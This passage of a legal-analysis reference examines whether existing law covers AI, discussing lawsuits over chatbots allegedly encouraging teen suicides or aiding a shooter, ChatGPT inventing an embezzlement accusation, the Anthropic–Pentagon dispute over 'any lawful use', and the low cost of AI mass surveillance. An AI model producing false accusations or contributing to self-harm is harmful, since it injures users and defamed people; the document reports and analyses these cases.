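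After the ruling, a Character.AI spokesperson said that the law takes time to adapt to new technology, Futurism reported. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle Garcia's case and similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeals court reviewed Conway's order. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and said that it was looking for a buyer, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

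### The suits against OpenAI

Other families have raised the same questions in lawsuits against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI responded that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also listed Section 230 among its defences.

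In early 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 such suits and paused them until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' summary of eight of the suits, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

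Some of the newer cases are about harm to other people. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it and that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In a suit over the same shooting, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

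Not all of OpenAI's defences depend on the technology being new. A shop that sold a knife could also say that it did not know what the buyer would do with it. A court also does not need a special theory of AI to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes, though the evidence will be painful and hard to weigh. The harder legal questions, which Garcia's settlement left open, are whether a conversation can be a defective product and whether the company has a free-speech defence.

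### A false accusation that nobody wrote

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers gun rights, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had filed against Washington state's attorney general. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, the summaries were accurate. When he gave it a link instead, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links, but when he tried again it summarised a nonexistent case in which the group accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl found within a couple of hours that the accusation was false, and never published it.

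Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Judge Tracie Cason gave several reasons, any one of which would probably have been enough:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl had the real complaint.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. Cason noted its efforts to reduce such errors and declined to treat the release of an imperfect model as careless in itself.
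- Walters was a public figure, so he had to show "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He had no evidence of this.
- He admitted that he had suffered no actual harm.

OpenAI deserved to win on these facts, since the only reader didn't believe the accusation and nobody lost anything. The reasoning about warnings would be troubling if courts applied it more widely. A newspaper could not escape liability by printing "some of this may be wrong" on the front page, and AI companies encourage people to rely on their chatbots. The point about negligence is stronger, because if every false sentence proved carelessness, OpenAI would in effect be liable without fault, which American defamation law does not allow in a case like this.

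A plaintiff who is not a public figure and has lost money would have a better chance. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over AI-generated search summaries. The company says the summaries falsely reported a state lawsuit against it and that customers cancelled contracts as a result.

### Rules that ask what someone meant

The malice requirement assumes that a false statement has an author with a state of mind. For a newspaper, that is the reporter or editor. ChatGPT's sentence about Walters had no such author. Nobody at OpenAI had seen it, and a model does not know things in the sense that defamation law has in mind. Several other rules in these cases raise the same difficulty:

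| Rule | Required state of mind | Who could have had it |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligent misrepresentation** (Moffatt) | Lack of reasonable care | The airline |
| **Disparate impact** (Mobley) | None | Nobody needs to |
| **Strict product liability** (Garcia, Raine) | None | Nobody needs to |
| **Defamation of a public figure** (Walters) | Knowing that the statement is false, or recklessness | Unclear |
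| **Encouraging a suicide** (the October 2026 suits against OpenAI) | Acting deliberately | Unclear |
| **Florida's ban on simulating sex online for a child under 16** (Garcia) | Intent, and at least reason to know that a child is watching | Unclear |

Conway let the claim under the Florida ban continue because neither side had properly argued whether the messages to Sewell counted as simulated sex. Goldman objected that Conway had not asked how the defendants could have had the required state of mind. The criticism is fair, because a company can design a flirtatious character without anyone intending a particular conversation with a particular child.

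In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) defends the view that general law can handle new technology (discussed in the section on writing AI rules) and remarks that "Fraud is still fraud." Fraud is a poor example because it normally requires someone to know that a statement is false, so a customer could lose money because of a chatbot's false statement without anyone having committed fraud. The customer might still win under a rule that does not require such knowledge, as Moffatt did.

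Courts could look for intent in the people who built the system. If engineers knew that a model often invented criminal records and released it anyway, that might count as recklessness. But judges have usually asked about the particular statement, and engineers who know that a model makes mistakes in general may not know that a given sentence is false.

A simpler answer is to ask what the company did after someone told it about the falsehood. Law professor Eugene Volokh has argued for a similar approach. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck said he warned Meta in August 2024 that its chatbot was falsely linking him to the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, and that the claims continued for months. If so, people at Meta knew about the falsehood, and the malice rule could apply in the ordinary way. Meta settled his lawsuit in August 2025, before a court ruled on it.

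## The Pentagon's demand for “any lawful use” of AI

The AI companies in the last section wanted courts to apply fewer rules to their products. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wanted more limits on its product than the law imposes, and in early 2026 this led to a dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon said the law was enough and excluded the company from defence work. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it could do that.

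### A memo and two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down. Lin is also hearing the Workday case.

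Anthropic already let the military use Claude in ways that ordinary customers could not, such as for offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence. It banned two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the limits technically.

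In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In a memo of 9 January 2026, with a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services.

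Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent the next weeks exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. If Anthropic still refused after three days, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

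Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal label on 3 March. The government had never before applied the label to an American company, according to *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law.

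### What OpenAI agreed to

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI had agreed in principle to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI said that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to power autonomous weapons. But the first clause of the contract, as OpenAI initially published it, reads "The Department of War may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". (Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

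OpenAI said it had other protections. The contract cited the surveillance laws and weapons policies in force when the parties signed it, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The models would run only in data centres, and OpenAI would keep control of its safety software and have its own staff involved.

Astral Codex Ten was not convinced. It argued that a court would normally take "lawful" to mean lawful at the time of use, and that the later clauses probably did not override the first one. It also noted that a model in a data centre can steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. The remaining safeguard was the safety software, but OpenAI had published too little about it for anyone to judge. If the software did block some lawful uses, OpenAI would have been using it to enforce the kind of limit that the Pentagon had refused to accept in writing from Anthropic.

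### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under the newer law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, while the rest of the dispute went to Lin in California.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | An older statute on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
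| **Risk it covers** | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| **Why the court thought the Pentagon acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | Label unlawful (27 August 2026) | Label upheld, two to one (25 September 2026) |

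The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the California case. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. After evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal decision that the two sides were "very close". By April, news outlets were reporting that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's newest model.

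Lin also held that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using an old one indefinitely, so the company could "manipulate" the product even with good intentions. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Amodei's campaigning for AI safety but did not think the campaigning had caused the label. According to his timeline, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the Pentagon tolerated the campaigning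 throughout 2024 and 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when he turned down the clause.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means something deceptive. Her reading fits the situation better than the majority's, although the majority can reply that Congress put "maliciously" beside only one verb. A saboteur hides what he has done to a product, whereas Anthropic told its customer about the limits in advance and offered to help it switch to another supplier. Every AI company trains new versions, so on the majority's reading any of them could be labelled a security risk for refusing a contract term. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that Katsas relied on a dictionary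 for key points, while Congress's discussions of the act suggest that it had other threats in mind.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

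### Both sides relied on the same gap

The Pentagon argued that laws already govern war and surveillance, that AI is one more tool, and that the military may use AI for anything it may lawfully do. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

Anthropic argued that AI was new, an argument people usually make to escape a rule. Amodei said that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways existing law "was not written to address", and concluded that someone should add a limit. He accepted that the law had a gap but rejected the usual inference that anything the law doesn't cover is acceptable.

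The two sides therefore agreed on more than it seemed. If the law already banned what Anthropic was worried about, "all lawful uses" would have excluded it too, and the Pentagon would have lost nothing by accepting the company's wording. The dispute mattered only if some mass surveillance of Americans or some fully autonomous weapons are legal.

### Data for sale

Many phone apps pass on their users' locations and habits to advertising companies. Data brokers gather these records and sell them, including to government agencies. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought location data from phones, including Americans' phones. Its staff needed special permission to search the Americans' data and had done so five times in two and a half years. The NSA confirmed in a letter released in January 2024 that it bought records of Americans' internet use.

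Agencies say they need no warrant to buy commercially available data, because buying what any company may buy is neither a search nor a seizure. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts phone and email companies from giving customers' records to the government, but it lets them share records other than the content of messages with private buyers. It does not stop a broker from reselling those records to an agency. Congress relied on phone companies to control access to the records, which made sense when hardly anyone else had them.

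Astral Codex Ten lists some phone location data as an exception because of the Supreme Court's 2018 *Carpenter* ruling. The Defense Intelligence Agency reads the ruling more narrowly, and told Congress that it concerned records the government demands, not records it buys.

*Chatrie*, the 2026 geofence ruling, makes that position harder to defend, because the government can no longer simply say that people lose all interest in their location once a company has it. If people keep a right in records that Google holds, it is not obvious why a broker should be able to sell that right for them. A landlord can't consent to a search of a tenant's flat. The government's best reply is that information on sale to any advertiser isn't private. A court could accept that, but Justice Kagan was unimpressed by the claim that Google's users had chosen to share their location, and tapping "allow" in a weather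 app is hardly a more considered choice.

It may take years for a court to decide. A defendant may find out in a criminal trial that the police bought his data, but someone whose movements are recorded in a military database will probably never find out.

In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying location data and communications records that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended. The Biden administration had objected that foreign governments and private companies could go on buying the same data. The bill's design was sensible, since the restriction depended on whether a purchase replaced a court order, not on which technology produced the record. But agencies could still have bought other data,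 such as shopping records, and the bill did not limit what they could do with information they already held.

### What it costs to read everything

AI makes the biggest difference in analyzing lawfully held data. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an agency that searches a month of text messages for mentions of a dissident. A keyword search for his name is easy, but he can avoid it by never writing his name. Finding every indirect reference used to require more human readers than anyone could afford.

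Suppose a million people each write 50 messages a day, averaging 10 words each. In a 30-day month, each person writes 15,000 words, which take an hour to read at 250 words a minute, roughly an ordinary reading speed. Reading everyone's messages would therefore take a million hours a month. To keep up, an agency would need about 6,000 full-time readers, each working 2,000 hours a year.

AI companies charge by the token, and the table assumes that three words make about four tokens. The model reads 20 billion tokens and writes a 300-word report on each person, which adds 400 million tokens. The table uses the prices that Anthropic charged for a small and a larger model released in late 2025, and prices for models of similar ability have probably fallen since. The table also assumes that a human reader costs $30 an hour and writes nothing.

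| | Human readers | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | $30 an hour | $1 per million tokens read, $5 per million written | $5 per million tokens read, $25 per million written |
| **Cost for a month** | $30 million | $22,000 | $110,000 |
| **Cost per person monitored** | $30 | About 2 cents | 11 cents |

The message volumes are guesses, but doubling them would roughly double every figure in the cost rows, so the comparison would hardly change. On these assumptions, the models are between about 270 and 1,400 times cheaper than people. The model will also make mistakes, and if it wrongly flagged one person in a hundred, 10,000 innocent people would be under suspicion. Five employees spending an hour on each case could check them all in a year, if the agency chose to pay them.

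The 1986 act generally bars phone and email companies from disclosing the content of private messages, so agencies cannot simply buy them. The calculation applies to text that an agency already holds lawfully or that people have posted in public. Combining location, shopping and browsing records into a profile has probably become cheaper in a similar way.

No statute ever set a limit of 6,000 readers. The limit was practical, like the short range of the model airplanes in the national parks, which kept the flying harmless although the permission did not mention it. A programme with thousands of readers also needed a large budget, which Congress might notice, and thousands of employees, who might object or talk to a journalist. With AI, a handful of engineers could run it. So the Pentagon's familiarity argument is weakest here. The law allows agencies to analyse data they have lawfully bought,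 but the people who left that permission in place could assume that nobody would ever read most of it.

Anthropic's side can also overstate the gap in existing law. Astral Codex Ten warns that the government could give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score and says this is currently lawful. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, and a loyalty score based on political opinions would very likely be such a record. But the act has an exception for authorised law enforcement, and people can't easily challenge a record they don't know exists.

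### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons like any others. Commanders may not aim at civilians, for example, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. But the rules written specifically for these weapons come mostly from the Pentagon, in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

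The directive's call for "appropriate" human judgment does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive does not define "appropriate", and the government has called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Deciding when to switch on a system that then picks its own targets could count as human judgment. This makes sense for a ship facing a volley of missiles, where a sailor would be too slow to approve each shot, but it would be reckless for a drone hunting individuals in a city. The directive leaves the Pentagon to decide which of these cases a new weapon resembles.

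The directive requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before both development and use. These steps may well keep bad weapons out of service, so Astral Codex Ten is a little unfair in concluding that such policies impose no meaningful constraint. But all of those officials work for the secretary, who can also rewrite the directive. Since late 2023 the law has required the secretary to tell Congress within 30 days of changing it, though the changes don't need Congress's approval.

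A contract for "any lawful use" would therefore loosen whenever the Pentagon loosened its own policy. The Pentagon itself chose the word "appropriate" in that policy, whereas Congress at least chose the word "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution, even if executive branch lawyers read it narrowly.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was more a manufacturer's warning about its product than an argument that existing law did not fit a new technology. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for the job and offered to help with research to improve it. Such warnings are common, and Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails.

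A legal argument would have to rest on a different worry, that soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as an order to fire on protesters, and machines might not. Astral Codex Ten ranks this worry above reliability. Like the cost of readers, soldiers' ability to refuse is a safeguard that nobody had to write down while every army was made up of people. The directive doesn't replace it, because a weapon that carries out one commander's unlawful order can still satisfy a rule about human judgment.

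### How clear the limits were

Wittes (2026), the editor of the legal site Lawfare, supported Anthropic's lawsuit in *The Situation* and called the government's conduct "a gross abuse", but thought the company had drawn its lines badly. He pointed out that governments have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Anthropic had defined its own term only loosely and had not said whether it would object to a system that shoots down drones and missiles, whose falling debris regularly kills people. He also suspected the weapons dispute was largely hypothetical, because he thought the military had no fully autonomous weapon it wanted Claude to run.

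He took the surveillance dispute more seriously but found the wording worse. "Mass surveillance" is not a term in American law. Cameras that check every face at the Pentagon's door against pictures of known terrorists are a legal form of mass surveillance. A ban on analysing large sets of data about Americans could stop the military from studying disease or checking how many Americans live in an area it is thinking of bombing.

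Wittes suggested a narrower ban, on helping to secretly acquire bulk data about Americans without a warrant or other legal process. It would cover satellite images and medical records as well as communications, but not the analysis of data the government already had. This is clearer than Anthropic's wording, but it leaves out analysis, which is what AI changes most. An agency can buy data from a broker without Claude's help. It needs a model to make sense of the data afterwards, and Wittes's rule would allow that.

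There is also little public evidence that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance with Claude. Hegseth has said it would not do this, and Lin's order describes no such project. Wittes presumed that some current uses would conflict with Anthropic's limit but did not name one. The Pentagon may have wanted only to avoid asking a supplier's permission in an emergency. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If his account is right, he had good reason to reject that arrangement. That reason is weaker against a fixed limit that requires no call, and the absence of a surveillance plan today is a poor guide to what a later secretary might order.

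### Should a company set the limit?

The strongest objection to Anthropic concerns who decides how the military uses AI. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. A different company might use the same power to refuse weapons for an ally that most Americans want to defend.

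Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon disputed the latter because an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's role in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Before the department imposed the label, however, Anthropic told it that the company had no objection to that use.

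A veto would let a company stop an operation the military had decided on. Anthropic could not do that, because it could enforce its limits only by going to court or ending the contract. The limits were closer to an ordinary decision about what to sell, and the Pentagon could respond by buying from another company. In Wittes's view, that should have ended the matter. The objection has more force if no other company can supply a comparable model, because then a seller's terms start to work like public policy. But Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors.

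For the same reason, a safeguard in a supplier's contract is weak. It covers only that company's product, and only while the customer wants it. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

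## When the argument is valid

Anthropic used the novelty argument to ask for an extra limit, but governments and companies have mostly used it to avoid limits. They are sometimes right, because a new technology can make an old rule unworkable.

### A chicken farm under a flight path

Judges long accepted the maxim that whoever owns land also owns everything above it, up to the heavens. Aircraft made that rule unworkable. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed it but kept some protection for landowners.

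The Causbys raised chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina. In 1942 army and navy planes began using the airport. The approved glide path crossed the farm at 83 feet, 18 feet above the tallest tree, and bombers sometimes flew low enough to blow old leaves off the branches. The noise and the landing lights kept the family awake. As many as ten chickens a day flew into the walls in fright and died. After losing about 150, the Causbys gave up the business and sued the government for taking their property without paying.

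The government replied that Congress had opened the air to the public and that the planes had never physically invaded the farm. Justice William Douglas, writing for the majority, accepted part of this. He wrote that the old maxim "has no place in the modern world", because it would allow countless trespass suits over every flight across the country. But he held that flights take property if they are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the owner's use of the land, even if the planes never touch the ground. He pointed out that an elevated railway at the same height would take part of the farm even if none of its supports stood there.

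The maxim had used the boundary line as a proxy for interference. Before aircraft, the things that crossed the line overhead were mostly objects like a neighbour's roof or a telephone wire, which usually got in the owner's way. A plane at 10,000 feet crosses the same line and bothers nobody. Douglas stopped relying on the line but still protected owners against interference. The same court had been much less flexible four years earlier, when it held that agents who listened through a lawyer's wall had not searched his office because the listening involved no entry.

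The justices did not decide whether the $2,000 a lower court had awarded the Causbys was the right amount. They sent the case back because the lower court had not specified how often, how low or for how long the government could fly. The "low and frequent" standard is also imprecise. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) notes that courts have given no clear answer on how high a landowner's rights reach against drones.

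Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought that Congress should settle such matters. He argued that noise and glare were at most a nuisance, and that nobody thinks an elevated train takes possession of the homes whose occupants it keeps awake. He reasonably feared that a constitutional rule set by judges would block better solutions that experts might devise and Congress might adopt. But Black would also have required the family to show that the planes had broken a rule of the federal aviation regulator, which would have let the government set the standard for judging its own flights.

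### The law of the horse

In 1996 the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook told an audience of internet lawyers in Chicago that their field was not worth treating as a separate subject. The published talk, *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook 1996), compares it to a course on horses. Courts decide many cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student who read all those cases would learn little about contracts or injuries. The student would do better to study those subjects with a few horse cases mixed in. Easterbrook advised developing sound general law and then applying it to computer networks.

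He also argued that lawyers know too little about technology to write special rules for it, and that their predictions, including his own, are usually wrong. For example, he expected that China would have to follow the international consensus if it wanted access to the rest of the network, but China has stayed connected and censors heavily.

Much of what has happened since supports him. A small-claims tribunal ruled against Air Canada without any special law of chatbots, and a court judged Telegram's tokens by a test from a 1946 case about orange groves. Sommer adds in *Against Cyberlaw* that tort law, the law of injuries, is not "the law of the automobile", even though the car accident is its standard case. He warns that law built around a technology can lock in a wrong guess about the future.

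The law professor Lawrence Lessig had been in the audience, and he gave his answer in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He thought the internet was worth studying because it exposes the unstated assumptions behind general rules. A shopkeeper who may not sell pornography to children can see that a customer is a child, but a website operator cannot. Shoppers would notice an employee who followed them and timed how long they looked at each shelf, and they could walk out, but they can't see the same monitoring online.

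Lessig identified four things that restrain people: law, social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning the way the physical world or a piece of software is built. For example, no law against seeing through walls was needed because people couldn't do it. When technology removes a restraint of this kind, the same law can protect people much less.

Easterbrook and Lessig disagreed most sharply about cost. Easterbrook accepted that cheap copying might call for more prosecutors, but wrote that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". On Lessig's account it sometimes does, because high costs had limited conduct that the law would otherwise have needed to limit. Lessig's argument is stronger, at least for surveillance. Agencies used to be unable to read everyone's messages because human readers cost too much, and AI models remove most of that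 cost.

People can also restore a lost restraint by changing the design of the technology, so not every lost restraint needs a new legal rule. After telephone networks went digital and became hard to tap, Congress required companies to design them so that the police could still tap them. Online age checks took longer. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down restrictions on indecent material online, and Lessig reads the decision as resting largely on the fact that websites had no affordable way to tell adults from children. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

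The argument's validity depends on whether the fact that a rule relied on still holds, and that fact need not involve a machine. Sommer's example is oil and gas, which have their own branch of property law because they seep under boundary lines, so a landowner can pump out what lay beneath a neighbour's field.

### Three kinds of doubt

Crootof and Ard think lawyers waste effort arguing over whether a technology is exceptional. They sort the doubts a technology raises into three kinds. Application uncertainties are about whether an existing rule covers the technology, normative uncertainties are about whether applying the rule would still serve its purpose, and institutional uncertainties are about who should decide.

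Their example is a speed limit and a self-driving car. The limit's wording may well cover the car. If the limit exists because human drivers react slowly, it may be pointless for a car that reacts faster, but if it exists to reduce pollution, it matters just as much. A court can extend the limit to the car but cannot rewrite it. A legislature can rewrite it but has less expertise than the road safety agency, whose own expertise is more in roads than in robots.

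A good novelty argument can lead to a bad conclusion when the claimant shows, often correctly, that a rule does not apply and then acts as if that settled what should be allowed. Park managers conceded in 2014 that drones were not "aircraft", but that concession did not address whether people should fly them at bighorn sheep.

Crootof and Ard describe a starker case from the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilian objects. A group of experts concluded that bank and social security records are not "objects", because nobody can see or touch data. On that reading, an army may not blow up a bank branch but may wipe out its customers' accounts. The reading is defensible, as Chief Justice Taft's was when he limited the Fourth Amendment to material things. But it leaves out much of the harm.

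A claimant can also choose how to describe doubt about which rules apply. Suppose a country has one set of rules for houses and another for boats, and someone invents a houseboat. Both sets may apply, in which case a court can pick one or combine them, or the houseboat may raise problems that neither set was written to handle. Calling the doubt a "gap" strengthens the case for new law, and it also suits a company that wants to avoid any rules until the new law arrives.

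While the question is open, someone bears the risk. Under what Crootof and Ard call the permissive approach, a technology goes ahead until someone shows that it does serious harm. The people harmed are often scattered, and each has little reason to campaign. Doctors and scientists knew of health risks from leaded petrol in the 1920s, yet the industry held off regulation for more than fifty years. Under the precautionary approach, the maker must first show that the product is safe, as with new medicines in the United States. A drug company has the money and the motive to gather that evidence, but patients may die waiting for a treatment that works.

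Lawmakers can move quickly when the risk falls on them. About a year after the public first heard of deepfakes (fake videos made with AI), Congress ordered intelligence officials to report foreign deepfakes aimed at American elections.

### Restoring the balance

Orin Kerr, the surveillance-law scholar who filed a brief in *Chatrie*, had earlier offered a theory of how courts respond to new technology and how they should. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools, after which people start inventing them. Courts tighten the Fourth Amendment when a new tool makes evidence much easier for the police to get, and loosen it when a tool makes evidence much harder to get. Kerr compares judges to drivers who press the accelerator uphill and ease off downhill to keep a constant speed.

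The theory explains rules that otherwise look random. The police need a warrant to search a house but not a car, and Kerr traces the difference to the help that cars gave criminals. They also need a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house, because it lets them learn about the inside without going in. The theory fits *Katz*, the phone booth case, as well. Unlike most critics of the novelty argument, Kerr also accounts for cases in which technology has hurt the government.

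His critics say the theory fits any outcome. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, works through the heat sensor case, which divided the Supreme Court in 2001. On Kerr's reading, the majority compared the sensor with what officers could do in colonial times, and the dissenters compared it with modern methods such as drug-sniffing dogs. The theory gives no reason to prefer either baseline. Slobogin adds that even the colonial baseline could support either result. Anyone on the road could see smoke from the fires that heated colonial houses, so a judge who wanted to restore the old balance might have allowed the sensor.

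*Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book, makes the same complaint. It calls his theory "virtually unfalsifiable" as a description of what courts do, because the theory fits both a court that applies an old rule by analogy and a court that writes a new one. The review's best example is *Carpenter*, the ruling on phone location records. Kerr presents it as a leading case of adjustment but thinks it was wrong, because the records were not precise enough to justify a new rule. According to the review, he does not say how precise they would have to be. Kerr has conceded that his theory does not settle hard cases, and he doubts that a theory of this kind has to.

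Another objection is that the old balance may not have been worth keeping. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Equilibrium Adjustment and Second Amendment Doctrine* (2020), which considers Kerr's idea in relation to gun rights, points out that the idea does not require the original balance to have been good for society or morally acceptable. The problem also arises outside guns and policing. For example, few passengers would want to bring back New York's tight cap on taxi licences, which was also an old balance.

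Kerr argues that courts should usually wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because an early ruling is likely to be wrong. He accepts a temporary rule as an alternative. Waiting does reduce mistakes, but the harm it does depends on what happens in the meantime. The police could go on using geofence searches while the courts considered them, and Google had all but ended the method by the time the justices ruled. If the claimant may carry on until a court decides, waiting in practice favors the claimant.

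### A test

These works and the seven cases suggest six questions to ask anyone who says that a rule does not cover a new technology. The combination is this reference's own.

1. What harm was the rule for?
2. Which proxy did the technology break?
3. Did the harm shrink, or did only the proxy fail?
4. Does any safeguard replace the old one?
5. Is the claimant also the judge?
6. Does the claimant accept the old category where it brings benefits and reject it where it brings duties?

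In most cases, the argument's validity depends on whether the new technology reduced the harm the rule addresses. High-altitude flight does landowners no harm, so the government's argument in *Causby* was valid for planes at that height. It failed at 83 feet, where the harm was as real as that of any trespass. When the harm remains and only the rule's proxy for it has failed, the novelty argument is a good reason to reword the rule but a poor one for leaving people unprotected.

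Courts have responded to new technology in the wrong way before, by weakening legal protection as injuries increased. According to Crootof and Ard, people hurt in accidents under early American law mainly had to prove who had caused the injury. When factories and railways began injuring far more people, judges started to require proof of carelessness too, possibly to protect young industries.

The argument can be acceptable even if the harm the existing rules address remains, provided another safeguard replaces those rules. The reserves behind dollar tokens may be such a safeguard. But the safeguard has to work in practice. The 1934 ban on intercepting and divulging phone calls, for example, did not stop the FBI's wiretapping.

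Unlike the other questions, the ones about the judge and about consistency cannot show that the argument is wrong. Lawyers sometimes reach the right answer about their own employer. These two questions help decide how far to trust the claimant's account of the harm, and who should carry the burden of proof while the matter is open. The administration gave people reason for some suspicion when it called the boat strikes an armed conflict but not hostilities, and so did Uber when it advertised private drivers and then told a judge that it only supplied software.

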